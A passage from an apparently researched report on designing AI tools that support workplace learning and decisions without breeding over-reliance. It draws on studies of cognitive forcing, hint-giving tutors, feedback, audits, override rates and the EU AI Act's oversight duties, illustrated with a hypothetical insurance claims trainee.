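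The evidence is also mixed on whether forcing mainly helps people who already enjoy thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, people who said they enjoyed such thinking correctly chose both the ingredient to remove and its replacement in 11% of cases with forcing and 2% without. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% could have been due to chance. But both groups improved by about the same amount on the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% among those who enjoyed thinking hard and from 9% to 26% among the others. Only those who enjoyed thinking hard liked the forcing versions less than the ordinary ones.

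A third worry is that the effects wear off. The food experiment took about 15 minutes and the one with AI plans about an hour, so neither shows what people do after three months. By then, trainees may have learned to click any answer just to see the software's suggestion. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, mentions research in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse. It also mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors, who can stop paying attention to frequent prompts. An employer could check whether the effects are fading by tracking how long trainees spend on their first answers and how often those answers are right.

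### Explanations that make checking cheaper

*Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that explanations can make people accept right and wrong AI recommendations alike. One reason, according to Ghosh and colleagues, is that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Many designers have hoped that explanations would instead help people spot bad reasoning and reject wrong advice.

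Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed a different reason in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of being right, and that most explanations do little to reduce that effort. Checking an explanation of an answer about a written passage may take as long as reading the passage. If an AI estimates the calories in a meal by listing a figure for each ingredient, the person has to judge several numbers instead of one.

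They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, where solving the maze alone took much more effort, the explanation reduced over-reliance. It helped more when it was easier to follow. People also relied less on wrong answers when they earned more money for a correct one.

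A simplified version of this argument shows when the claims trainee should check a suggestion. Let *p* be the chance that the suggestion is wrong, *d* the chance that she would notice, *V* the value to her of avoiding the error, and *c* the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *V* > *c*

Suppose that the software is wrong on 15% of claims, that she would catch half of its errors by checking, and that avoiding an error is worth an hour of her time. Checking a claim is then worth 0.15 × 0.5 × 60 = 4.5 minutes. If checking means reading the whole file for ten minutes, she will accept the suggestion without checking. If the screen shows the plumber's remark about staining next to the policy clause on slow leaks, she can check in one minute and probably will.

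If the software improves until it is wrong on only 2% of claims, checking a claim is worth 36 seconds of her time, so she will skip even the one-minute check. Better software therefore gives people less reason to look for its remaining errors, unless designers make checking even quicker or employers reward it more.

Mazes suit this argument unusually well, because anyone can follow a highlighted path with their eyes. Few claims are so easy to check.

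Warren and colleagues found that people prefer evidence they can inspect. Their participants judged an AI's verdicts on factual claims and could open two source documents in the same window. They overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the screen also showed a written explanation, they used the documents less. In trial sessions with no time limit, people had often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task and set a limit of five minutes per claim. An employer training new staff might prefer that they concentrate on the documents, as people did in the trial sessions.

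Putting the documents on the same screen probably matters. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people over-relied less on answers that listed sources, even though they opened a source only 22–28% of the time. Some people may have taken the list itself as a reason to trust the answer, which would be risky if the sources did not support it.

Making checking easier can slow learning. If the software always highlights the remark about staining, the trainee will catch more errors but get less practice at finding such remarks. She would learn more if the highlight appeared after she had searched the file herself.

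### Saying when the software is unsure

Software can express uncertainty as a number, in words such as "I'm not sure, but", or by describing conflicting evidence. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which first-person wording like this reduced people's reliance on a language model's answers. This is useful if the model hedges mainly when it is wrong, but if it hedges on everything, people will also reject good answers.

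Suppose the insurer's software makes 15 errors in 100 claims and marks 20 claims as uncertain. If ten of the errors are among those 20, the trainee can find two-thirds of all the errors by checking only the marked claims. If the marks are unrelated to accuracy, she can expect to find only three. Even when the marks are useful, five errors remain in the other 80 claims, and she may read those files less carefully because they are unmarked.

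The evidence for such displays is modest. One of the ordinary versions in the food experiment showed a confidence percentage whenever the AI was unsure, but did not perform significantly better than the version with explanations alone. Warren and colleagues compared ordinary explanations with ones that pointed out where the sources agreed or conflicted, but participants still found the sources themselves more useful. For the trainee, a note that the customer and the plumber disagree about when the leak began would give her something to investigate, unlike a confidence figure of 72%.

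### Hints instead of answers

Designers can also instruct an AI to give hints instead of the answer. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly 1,000 high-school students learning mathematics. The participants were not workers, but the trial compared two versions of the same AI in a way that no workplace study described so far has done.

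*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the trial, which took place at a school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, some with a plain chat tool based on GPT-4, and some with a GPT-4 tutor that gave step-by-step hints and was instructed not to reveal the answer. Practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades.

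| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| Plain GPT-4 chat | 42% | 27% |
| GPT-4 tutor with hints | 65% | 32% |

These scores are the averages of students without AI plus the estimated effects. Relative to those averages, the plain tool raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The hint tutor raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss in the exam. Its estimated effect on the exam was −0.4 percentage points, with a range of roughly −3 to +2 points based on the standard error.

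The hint tutor prevented the harm, but students who used it learned no more than they would have with their books, even though they scored more than twice as high during practice. They still believed it had improved their exam results. Students who used the plain tool learned less but did not think they had. An employer who asked trainees whether an AI tutor was working could get the wrong answer about both tools.

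The trial also does not isolate the effect of hints. The hint tutor had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, whereas the plain tool gave the right answer only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues argue that the plain tool's errors were not the main problem, because exam results were only weakly related to how often it reasoned wrongly on the matching practice problem. The most common message students sent it was "What is the answer?", which fits their view that students relied on it instead of solving problems themselves. Even so, some of the hint tutor's advantage may come from the teachers' notes.

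A much larger trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), found an actual gain. University teachers designed AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied science and mathematics. The trial covered 7,200 students over three semesters, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools at once or a term later. On exams taken without AI, students in classes with the tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). The gain was 0.26 in an analysis that treated each class as one unit.

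Most of the teachers required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer. That is consistent with the case for hints and for answering first, but the trial was too small to compare the designs, which also included role-play, simulations and extra practice questions. Teachers who spent time designing a tool may also have improved the rest of their course. Still, the gain appeared over whole terms, so these designs did not lose their effect within a week or two, though few classes used the tools for more than one term.

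Hints are also hard to enforce. One teacher changed the AI's instructions several times, but it kept giving away answers to questions meant for class discussion. Learners can also usually open another chatbot. When Liu and colleagues let people use an assistant however they liked for fraction problems, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers and 27% for hints or clarification. A "learning mode" that staff can turn off may therefore have little effect on those who need it most. Some of the main AI companies have offered such modes since 2025, but Fan found no published study, up to mid-2026, of whether any improved learning.

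### Feedback on the learner's own attempt

AI can let learners finish a task unaided and then comment on the result. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) took this approach in the coaching trial mentioned earlier, reported in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*. American adults each had three short text conversations with a language model playing someone in distress, for example after losing a job or missing a promotion. After each of the first two conversations, some participants received about 120 words of feedback from an AI coach and could ask it questions. Others watched two videos of a human coach, totalling a minute and a half. Some had both, and a control group had neither.

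The coach encouraged people to ask questions and acknowledge feelings, and discouraged them from giving unsolicited advice. Its effect on a combined score for six skills was 0.98 standard deviations, while its effects on the individual skills ranged from 0.22 to 0.59. The videos alone raised the combined score by 0.55, and the coach and videos together raised it by 1.26.

Individual results varied a good deal around these averages. Only 22% of people with the AI coach improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 3% of the control group. Another language model scored the conversations on the same six skills that the coach taught, so people may partly have learned to meet its criteria. But independent human judges also tended to prefer the higher-scoring conversations. Kumar and colleagues estimate that if two conversations differed in score by the coach's average effect,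 judges would prefer the higher-scoring one about two-thirds of the time. The experiment took place in one session, so nobody knows how much people remembered a month later.

Participants were poor judges of their own replies. After their conversations, 87% said they had shown "quite a bit" or "very much" understanding of the other person's pain, but the language model rated only 9% as doing so effectively. People who think they are doing well have little reason to change, so just asking them to reflect may not help much.

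A semester-long feedback trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, which Fan describes, supports this. Students who received only prompts to reflect revised their work least, and those who received a mixture of prompts and direct advice revised it most. According to Fan, this was because novices often could not turn a reflective question into an action. Asking the claims trainee whether she has considered all the evidence will not help if she does not know what staining indicates. Telling her to find out how long such stains take to form would help more. However, revisions show only that students acted on the feedback, so the trial offers less evidence about what they learned.

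Reflection may be more useful when it prepares people for feedback. In *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (2025), students rated their confidence in each answer before they saw the AI's comments. They reported reading the comments most thoroughly when they had been confident but wrong, or unsure but right. Some found the comments too dense to read in a small window. A confidence rating takes a few seconds, and it would also show a supervisor which mistakes a trainee is unaware of.

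AI feedback can also reach the learner through a person. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a university course with 354 students and 1,366 essays. Teaching assistants either wrote feedback themselves or chose and edited suggestions from an AI system. Students who received the edited AI suggestions produced revisions that were half a standard deviation better. The teaching assistants could reject a bad comment before a student saw it, which a novice working alone with an AI coach could not reliably do. The revisions do not show whether students wrote a better first draft the next time.

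### Answering the mistake a learner is likely to make

An ordinary explanation gives reasons for the AI's answer, while a contrastive explanation gives reasons for choosing that answer over a plausible alternative. In a training tool, the alternative can be the answer the learner is likely to give. If new claims handlers often pay for slow leaks because the customer writes that the damage was sudden, the software can explain why the plumber's report matters more than the customer's description. This addresses the handlers' probable reasoning, which a list of facts for refusing the claim might not do.

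The software can ask for the trainee's answer first, or predict it from earlier trainees' mistakes. The teachers' notes in Bastani and colleagues' hint tutor did something similar. Ghosh and colleagues briefly summarise earlier experiments in which contrastive explanations, or explanations that left part of the reasoning to the reader, reduced over-reliance. These explanations sometimes also supported longer-term learning without making people less accurate at the time. The results are promising, but there is much less evidence for these explanations than for having people answer first.

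Contrastive explanations can also do harm when the software is wrong. In the earlier example of 100 claims, even the more accurate software was wrong in 29% of its disagreements with the trainee. In those cases, a contrastive explanation would give her reasons to doubt a correct answer and her own reasoning behind it. Such explanations are therefore much safer on practice claims, where senior handlers have already settled the right answer, than on live ones.

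### Help that fades as skill grows

A good mentor gives less help as a learner improves. Liu and colleagues argue that AI should do the same, since current assistants give complete answers almost every time anyone asks. Their experiments did not test this, because the researchers removed the assistant all at once. Withdrawing it gradually might have worked better, but a study would need to compare the two approaches.

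Fading could also reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Novices did little with reflective prompts alone, while students who could get complete answers at any time learned less. A trainee might start with direct feedback and worked examples, move on to hints, and finally work without help.

The hard part is deciding when to reduce the help. If the software uses scores a trainee earned with help, it will withdraw the help because it is working. The software needs enough answers that she gave alone. Suppose an insurer wants trainees to reach 90% accuracy on a type of claim, and the software removes hints from anyone who gets at least eight out of ten right unaided. A trainee whose true accuracy is only 70% has a 38% chance of passing. Requiring 17 out of 20 lowers her chance to 11%, but a trainee who is 90% accurate then has a 13% chance of failing and keeping hints she does not need.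 That mistake does little harm, because she can try again on the next 20 claims.

Like any proxy target, a count of correct answers can also be met without the skill it is meant to measure. A trainee may pass by getting twenty burst-pipe claims right without ever having seen a slow leak, so the software should test each kind of claim separately.

### The claims tool redesigned

The following design illustrates one way to combine these techniques, and nobody has tested it. It assumes the insurer has a stock of old claims with agreed answers, which the trainee can practise on before and alongside live work.

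1. **She answers first.** The practice file opens with no suggestion. She chooses "pay", "refuse" or "investigate", marks the evidence that decided it, and rates her confidence. On the kitchen-floor claim, she chooses "pay", marks the customer's statement that the pipe burst, and says she is sure.
2. **She gets a hint with something to do.** The software does not reveal the answer. It asks her to reopen the plumber's report and work out how long the damage took to form. If she is still wrong, it shows her the clause that excludes slow leaks.
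3. **She sees the contrast.** After her second attempt, the software gives the agreed answer and explains why the staining outweighs the customer's statement. Because she was confident and wrong, she is likely to read this carefully.
4. **She does some live claims the same way.** On ten of her forty live files, chosen at random, she answers before the suggestion appears. The software then puts its main evidence beside the policy clause, so that she can check it in about a minute, and points out any documents that conflict.
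5. **She looks for what the software has not flagged.** On some files with no warning, she searches for the invoice number herself before she sees the result of the software's own search. This gives her practice at finding the kind of problem that an unflagged claim can hide.
6. **The help fades.** When she gets 17 out of 20 first answers right on one type of claim, the software stops giving hints for that type. If her later answers get worse, the hints return. She continues to do a few claims each week with no suggestion at all, much as Bainbridge wanted operators to have some hands-on control in every shift.

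Steps 1 and 2 have the best support, although much of it comes from studies using food photographs and school mathematics. There is little evidence for steps 3 and 6. Step 5 is a guess, because the designs tested so far mostly deal with advice that people can see. It is based on the breast-screening readers who missed cancers that the AI had not marked.

The main drawback of answering first is the time it takes. If it adds four minutes to a file, doing it on ten live claims takes 40 minutes a day, while doing it on all forty would take more than two and a half hours. The insurer would then have to lower her daily target, or she would rush her first answers to get through the queue. Choosing the ten files at random also gives her a fair share of ordinary claims, and her first answers provide a running estimate of what she can do alone.

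This design gives the trainee less control over help than the version based on Shneiderman's quadrants, which let her choose how much to see. For the first months, the software and her supervisor decide when she sees a suggestion, because many learners ask for the answer when they can. She still decides every live claim and can reverse a payment for a few hours, as Shneiderman's interface rules would require. As her unaided results improve, the insurer can let her choose when to see suggestions, and by then she should be better able to tell when she needs them.

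## Socio-technical risk, organisational checks and legal duties

The redesigned claims tool could fail even if the software worked as intended. Answering before the AI does adds about 40 minutes to the trainee's day, and if the insurer still expects 40 files from her, she will rush her answers. Her manager wants to clear the queue, the vendor has delivered what it promised, and she is trying to meet her target.

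Socio-technical risk arises from how a tool, its users, their work and their organisation interact. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* points out that management's written rules only partly determine what staff do. Groups gradually settle on conventions, habits that members expect of one another. An insurer may require handlers to read every file, while the convention in the office is to read only those marked "investigate". A new trainee would pick up that convention in her first week, but a vendor's tests would not reveal it.

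### Speed targets and the time to check

Employers often buy software to save time, then decide how to use the time saved. Suppose a handler closes 40 files in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes, and new software halves the routine work to six minutes per file. If her target stays at 40, she has six minutes to check each suggestion, but if it rises to 75, she has 24 seconds. In the earlier example, a check was worth up to four and a half minutes of the trainee's time. The old target leaves enough time for that check, but the new one does not.

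*Verification-Conditioned Use* reports such targets in its interviews with 13 interns and junior developers. Three of them worked in teams whose deadlines and workload estimates already assumed that they would use AI. One of the three let AI write a business rule for a financial project without understanding it. The client noticed the error, and the team had to roll back operations.

One case cannot show that the deadline caused the mistake. The participants mostly said that deadlines did not decide whether they used AI, and that they used it when they could check the result. That is reassuring if true, but their answers may be biased, because a conscientious junior would want to say this. The experiment in which programmers handed over more work when they had one hour instead of four is better evidence that time matters, though it did not show that they accepted more errors.

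Managers may also raise targets before AI has saved any time. The trade publication HR Dive describes a survey by Culture Amp, which sells software for measuring employees' experience at work. Most senior executives expected AI to increase output, but 77% of employees said AI tools had only increased their workload.

An employer can protect review time by measuring how long a proper check takes before setting the target. It should also avoid penalising overrides, in which a person rejects the software's suggestion. Accepting a suggestion usually takes one click, whereas an override may require a written explanation and delay the file. If the trainee's appraisal counts only closed files, every override counts against her, even when she is right. The insurer could also ask for reasons on a random sample of accepted suggestions, so that agreeing is not always easier.

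These measures follow from the maze experiments, in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when checking was easier or accuracy paid more. An insurance office is a very different setting, and protected time is expensive. Spending two minutes on each of forty files takes 80 minutes a day, so an employer may prefer to spend longer on fewer files.

### Failures that no single user can see

Even a handler with plenty of time may see too few cases to notice that the software is failing. The clearest example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, while about 88% of its alerts were false. According to Sánchez, it correctly gave no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis.

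By those figures, about 66 in every 1,000 hospital stays involved sepsis. The model would have raised an alert in about 22 of them, missed the other 44, and raised about 159 false alerts. A nurse would have found a false alert unremarkable, since false alarms are common on a ward. The 44 missed cases produced no alert to question, and a doctor who diagnosed one independently would have had little reason to check what the model had shown.

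An audit must therefore include cases that the software did not flag. At the insurer, senior handlers could take a random sample of closed claims, read the full files without seeing the suggestions, and compare their decisions with the software's. If they read 300 claims marked "pay" and found no errors, the insurer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such suggestions were wrong. However, the sample might contain only two or three slow leaks, so the handlers should sample water-damage claims separately. They should repeat the audit whenever the vendor updates the software or the insurer changes its policies.

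The audit must also use the right standard. Sánchez describes a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using past spending on a patient as a stand-in for illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients who are equally ill, the algorithm selected too few of them. In a simulation covering 49,618 patients, Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected when the algorithm used spending, and 46.5% when it used illness.

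The algorithm predicted spending accurately, so testing it on the task its designers set would not have revealed the fault. The same could happen with a course recommender that accurately predicts which courses people will finish. Its auditors would have to check whether staff worked better after taking the courses, and whether the benefit differed between groups of employees.

Audits take experienced people away from other work. A less time-consuming addition is a regular meeting where handlers compare suggestions that seemed wrong. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* calls this "keeping the organization in the loop", meaning that specialists interpret the AI's output together and change their procedures accordingly. Five handlers who have each seen one strange water-damage claim may recognise a pattern that none could see alone. But handlers can only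 discuss errors that somebody noticed, so the meeting cannot replace the random sample.

### Responsibility without the means to judge

An organisation may respond to these problems by making a person responsible for every decision. In the immigration case, the solicitor who answered to his regulator had the knowledge and authority to check the citations. The claims trainee can refuse the kitchen-floor claim, but she may not know enough to see why she should refuse it.

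Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025) warn in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* that people in such positions can become "moral crumple zones". The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used this term for people who take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong AI recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. He also cites a September 2026 opinion article in which Sokol says England's National Health Service is facing its first negligence claims where AI may have played a part.

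Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a reason other than that the system produced it. At the claims desk, an adequate reason would be "the plumber found a fresh split in the pipe" rather than "the software suggested it". The trainee has to look at the evidence to write that, and her supervisor can see from it whether she understood. She could still write "agree with assessment" every time, though asking her to mark the document that decided the claim would make such empty answers a little harder. Staff will still write defensively if managers mainly use the records to find someone to blame.

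A record of reasons does not give the trainee knowledge or authority. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, point out that knowing that human oversight matters does not settle what form it should take, who should do it or when. Human oversight means that particular people have both the duty and the practical ability to monitor, question, override or stop a system, which is much more than having a person review every decision.

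A more useful rule would name a senior handler to read any water-damage claim above a set value before the insurer pays. The handler could reverse the decision, and could switch off AI suggestions for that type of claim while the vendor investigated an error. The trainee could pass a claim to the handler without losing credit for it. If the insurer still gave decisions to a trainee who could not judge them, it should treat the resulting errors mainly as its own.

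### Juniors who stop doing the work that trains them

The insurer will have such senior handlers in ten years only if some of today's trainees learn to judge claims. In 12 of the 13 interviews reported in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, junior developers said they now asked AI instead of senior colleagues how to implement something or which code library to use. Their questions to senior colleagues were now mostly about business rules, company conventions and system design.

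This has some advantages. One participant said he now arrived with a much more precise question, which presumably saves the senior colleague time. But a mentor also learns from basic questions what a junior does not understand. If the claims trainee asks AI what staining on a floorboard means, her supervisor never discovers that she did not know. He may then assume that she can judge leaks, and give her harder claims.

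The developers also said that AI now wrote much of the simple code that juniors used to write, and that employers increasingly valued the ability to judge code. *Verification-Conditioned Use* calls this a "formative paradox", because people used to learn to judge code by writing it. The argument is close to Bainbridge's point that operators cannot take over a process they have never run. However, the interviewers recruited participants largely through personal contacts, and most worked in one part of Brazil. Many participants thought they were learning less deeply, but nobody tested their skills.

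The wider claim that companies using AI will train too few skilled people rests mainly on economic models. Fan cites three, by Ide, by Garicano and Rayo, and by Afrouzi and colleagues. In such models, automating entry-level tasks removes the way juniors acquire tacit skill, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The models show what would follow if their assumptions were true, but do not measure whether it has happened.

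Fan also cites early evidence that firms adopting AI have hired fewer juniors. This evidence fits the models but does not show that the juniors who were hired learned less. Some of the Brazilian developers blamed AI for the difficulty of finding a first job, while others described a generally tight market. Fan says that nobody has shown that AI is eroding skill formation across a whole population.

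Employers can protect some time for practice before that evidence is available. *Verification-Conditioned Use* suggests that mentors should ask about basic understanding instead of waiting for questions, and that trainees should do some exercises without AI. A supervisor could pick one accepted suggestion a week and ask the trainee to explain why it was right. This has not been tested as a programme, but it would take little time and would uncover gaps in understanding that the trainee no longer reveals by asking questions.

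There is less agreement about which tasks to protect. HR Dive reports a warning from Dirk Lindebaum, a professor at the University of Bath, that expertise fades when workers stop engaging directly with important processes. He considers AI compatible with knowledge held in rules, data and digitised routines, but not with analytical judgement or with what people learn from hands-on experience or an organisation's culture. By this reasoning, the trainee could let software look up policy numbers but should practise deciding whether a leak was sudden.

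Lindebaum also says that people cannot develop such knowledge by reading AI-generated text. That seems too strong, since people who only read an AI's rewritten cover letter later wrote better letters. The best division probably depends on whether a good example shows the learner how to produce another.

Protected practice time is easy to cancel in a busy month. The insurer pays for it immediately, but the benefit comes years later and may go to a competitor if the trainee leaves. A fixed afternoon each week, with the trainee's target lowered to match, would be harder to cancel than practice that is only encouraged.

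### Override rates, planted errors and unassisted tests

The override rate is the share of suggestions that a person rejects. It is the easiest measure to collect because the software already records each decision, but it is hard to interpret because someone who misses most errors can have the same rate as someone who catches them all. For example, two handlers could each override 5% of suggestions, one by catching every error from software that is 95% accurate and the other by catching only a quarter of the errors from software that is 80% accurate.

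Sánchez lists other reasons for a rate close to zero. The cases may be simple, or the way the work is organised may leave no opportunity to disagree. A high rate is not necessarily good either, because people who receive too many alerts may start dismissing them without reading.

The claims trainee's figures show how the override rate can mislead. With the 85% accurate software, she overrides 4.65 suggestions in every 100, and only 2.1 of those overrides are correct. With the 60% accurate software and the same habits, she overrides 7.4 in every 100. A manager might conclude that she had become more careful, when the software had become less accurate.

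Override rates are more useful when auditors also check a sample of the suggestions that people accepted. If nearly all of those were right, a low rate is probably harmless. The insurer could also assign similar claims to handlers at random and look for large differences in their override rates. If most handlers override about 5% of suggestions and one has accepted 500 in a row, a supervisor should ask why. The insurer should not set a target for overrides, because staff could meet it by rejecting suggestions at random.

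An employer can test attention more directly by planting wrong suggestions in cases where it knows the right answer, then counting how many a person catches. Researchers did this in the mammography experiment and in the trial with AI-trained doctors. Sánchez covers planted errors only as a research method, so there is little basis for saying how well they would work as a routine check.

Measuring one person's detection rate precisely would take a long time. If the employer altered one suggestion in every hundred, a trainee who handles 800 claims a month would see eight planted errors in that time, and about twenty in ten weeks. If she caught 12 of those 20, her estimated detection rate would be 60%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 78%.

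The planted errors must also resemble those the software makes. Even careless staff would notice a suggestion to pay a car claim under a home policy, so the test would overstate their vigilance. Auditors could reuse real mistakes from earlier claims, and could remove the warning from a file with a duplicate invoice to see whether anyone notices the duplicate. In tests on live claims, the system would have to stop any wrong payment before it went out. Hospitals should use old cases, because a planted error that nobody caught could injure a patient.

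Staff may resent being tricked, or reject good suggestions because they suspect a test. Telling them in advance that tests will happen would be fairer, but it would probably make them more careful than usual. An employer that mainly wants to prevent errors might welcome the extra care, but it would learn less about how staff behave when they don't expect a test.

Neither method shows what the trainee could do without the software, so the insurer needs periodic unassisted tests. Sánchez proposes such tests to detect changes in clinicians' skill, but treats them as a question for research because nobody knows how often to test, how small a decline a test could detect, or how much changes in the mix of cases would distort the results. The dispute over colonoscopy shows how hard it can be to detect a change in skill, even with thousands of procedures.

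A test of 40 claims would measure one trainee's accuracy only roughly. If she got 70% right, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, so a fall from 75% to 65% between two tests could easily be due to chance. Combining the results of 20 trainees would reduce the margin to about three points, which is precise enough to judge a training programme. If the trainee recorded her first answers on ten live claims a day and took them seriously, she would produce about 200 answers a month, with a margin of about six points.

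Unassisted tests should probably come first for a trainee, because they are the only one of these measures that shows whether she is learning. But they do not show how she uses the software. A trainee who scores 90% alone may still accept every suggestion when she is busy, so an insurer that relies on her to catch errors also needs audits or planted errors.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these checks legal duties, but most of the duties relevant here do not yet apply. The Act entered into force in August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended it with effect from 27 July 2026.

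The Act gives different duties to providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the amended text, defines a deployer as any person or organisation using an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. If the insurer operates in the EU, it is a deployer and its software vendor is a provider. The Act can also cover companies outside the EU when people use the AI system's output in the EU.

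Some of the Act's duties already apply in December 2026. Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and covers the claims software whether or not the Act classes it as high-risk. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that staff were sufficiently literate in AI. The European Union weakened this duty in July 2026, so providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

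AI literacy in the Act means being able to deploy AI in an informed way and being aware of its benefits and risks. The trial with AI-trained doctors suggests that meeting the literacy duty will not by itself prevent over-reliance.

Article 5, which has also applied since February 2025, bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as drawing on biometric data, such as facial images. The ban would therefore probably cover an AI coach that judged a trainee's mood from her face or voice, but probably not one that commented only on the text of her replies.

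The stricter duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses in several areas, including education, vocational training and employment. The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in products such as medical devices, which the Act covers separately, the duties begin on 2 August 2028.

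Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, according to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal. The Act calls this tendency automation bias and specifically mentions systems that give recommendations for decisions made by people.

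Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The 2026 amendment did not change Article 14, Article 26 or the list of uses in Annex III.

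The list covers systems according to their purpose, so it can include one tool and leave out a similar one. The following classifications are interpretations of the Act's text, and courts or regulators may disagree with some of them.

| Tool | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Software that marks trainees' work at a vocational college, or uses the marks to choose their next exercise | High-risk |
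| Practice scores that an employer uses to evaluate staff or decide promotions | High-risk |
| Software that assigns claims to handlers according to their past behaviour | High-risk |
| An insurer's in-house tutor that shows scores only to the trainee | Unclear |
| A recommender that lists optional courses and plays no part in appraisals | Probably outside the list |
| Software that suggests "pay" or "refuse" on home insurance claims | Probably outside the list |
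| A general chatbot that explains policies or drafts letters | Outside the list in ordinary use |

The in-house tutor is hard to classify because the education entries refer to "educational and vocational training institutions", which the Act does not define, and an insurer's training department may or may not count as one. The claims software does not seem to be covered, because the insurance entry applies only to risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

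An employer can change a tool's legal classification by using it for a different purpose. If the insurer adapted a general chatbot to rate its trainees' performance, the chatbot could become high-risk and the insurer could take on a provider's duties. A simple count of overrides is unlikely to be an AI system, but monitoring software that used AI to analyse those records and rate individual handlers would probably be high-risk too.

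A listed system is also exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and profiling includes the automated evaluation of someone's performance at work. A provider could therefore rarely use it for software that scores trainees.

Older products may be exempt from the duties for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the rules cover a high-risk system already on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to the European Union, the exemption also covers later copies of the same model. An employer could therefore buy an unchanged scoring tool in 2029 and have none of these duties. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

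Even when the rules apply fully, they will do little to protect learning. The overseer of a high-risk tutor would normally be a trainer who can question its scores, so the duty on automation bias is aimed at the trainer. These duties do not require an employer to check whether a trainee can work unaided. Workers may get more protection from national law or negotiation, because Article 2 allows member states to keep or introduce rules that protect workers better, and collective agreements to do the same. A union could, for example, bargain for protected practice time.

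### Whether human oversight makes unsafe systems acceptable

Critics argue that human oversight can make matters worse by letting a company use a system that nobody would accept on its own. The company, they say, reassures regulators and customers that a person makes the final decision, but that person cannot reliably catch the system's errors and takes the blame for them. The company then has less reason to improve the system. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes an expert who complains that many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once someone is looking over it.

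The experiments on wrong advice provide good evidence that overseers miss many errors. Kennedy and colleagues add further support, citing a study for the European Commission in which people overseeing algorithmic decisions oversaw them correctly only about half the time. They attribute the lapses mainly to people's wish to serve their organisation's goals. The study concerned discrimination, so the figure does not carry over to insurance claims, but it suggests that better knowledge alone would not solve the problem.

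The claims trainee using the 85% accurate software did slightly worse than the software would have done alone, yet the insurer could truthfully say that a person had reviewed every claim.

Kennedy and colleagues point out that developers of educational software rarely provide real-time monitoring, so teachers usually see what a system has done only afterwards, in dashboards, reports or assessments. By then, a trainee may have spent a month on the wrong exercises.

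The AI Act's wording does not fully answer the criticism. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. It also says the duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. A vendor can warn users about over-reliance, but the insurer sets the targets that leave them no time to act on the warning. People can also be aware of automation bias and still follow bad advice.

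Defenders of oversight can reply that an imperfect reviewer is often better than none. The breast-screening readers, for example, still found 39% of the cancers that the AI had missed. The Act also sets separate requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data quality, accuracy and robustness, so a provider cannot lawfully make up for a poor system just by adding a reviewer. Article 26 requires overseers to have competence and authority, which gives a regulator grounds to object to an overseer who could not do the job.

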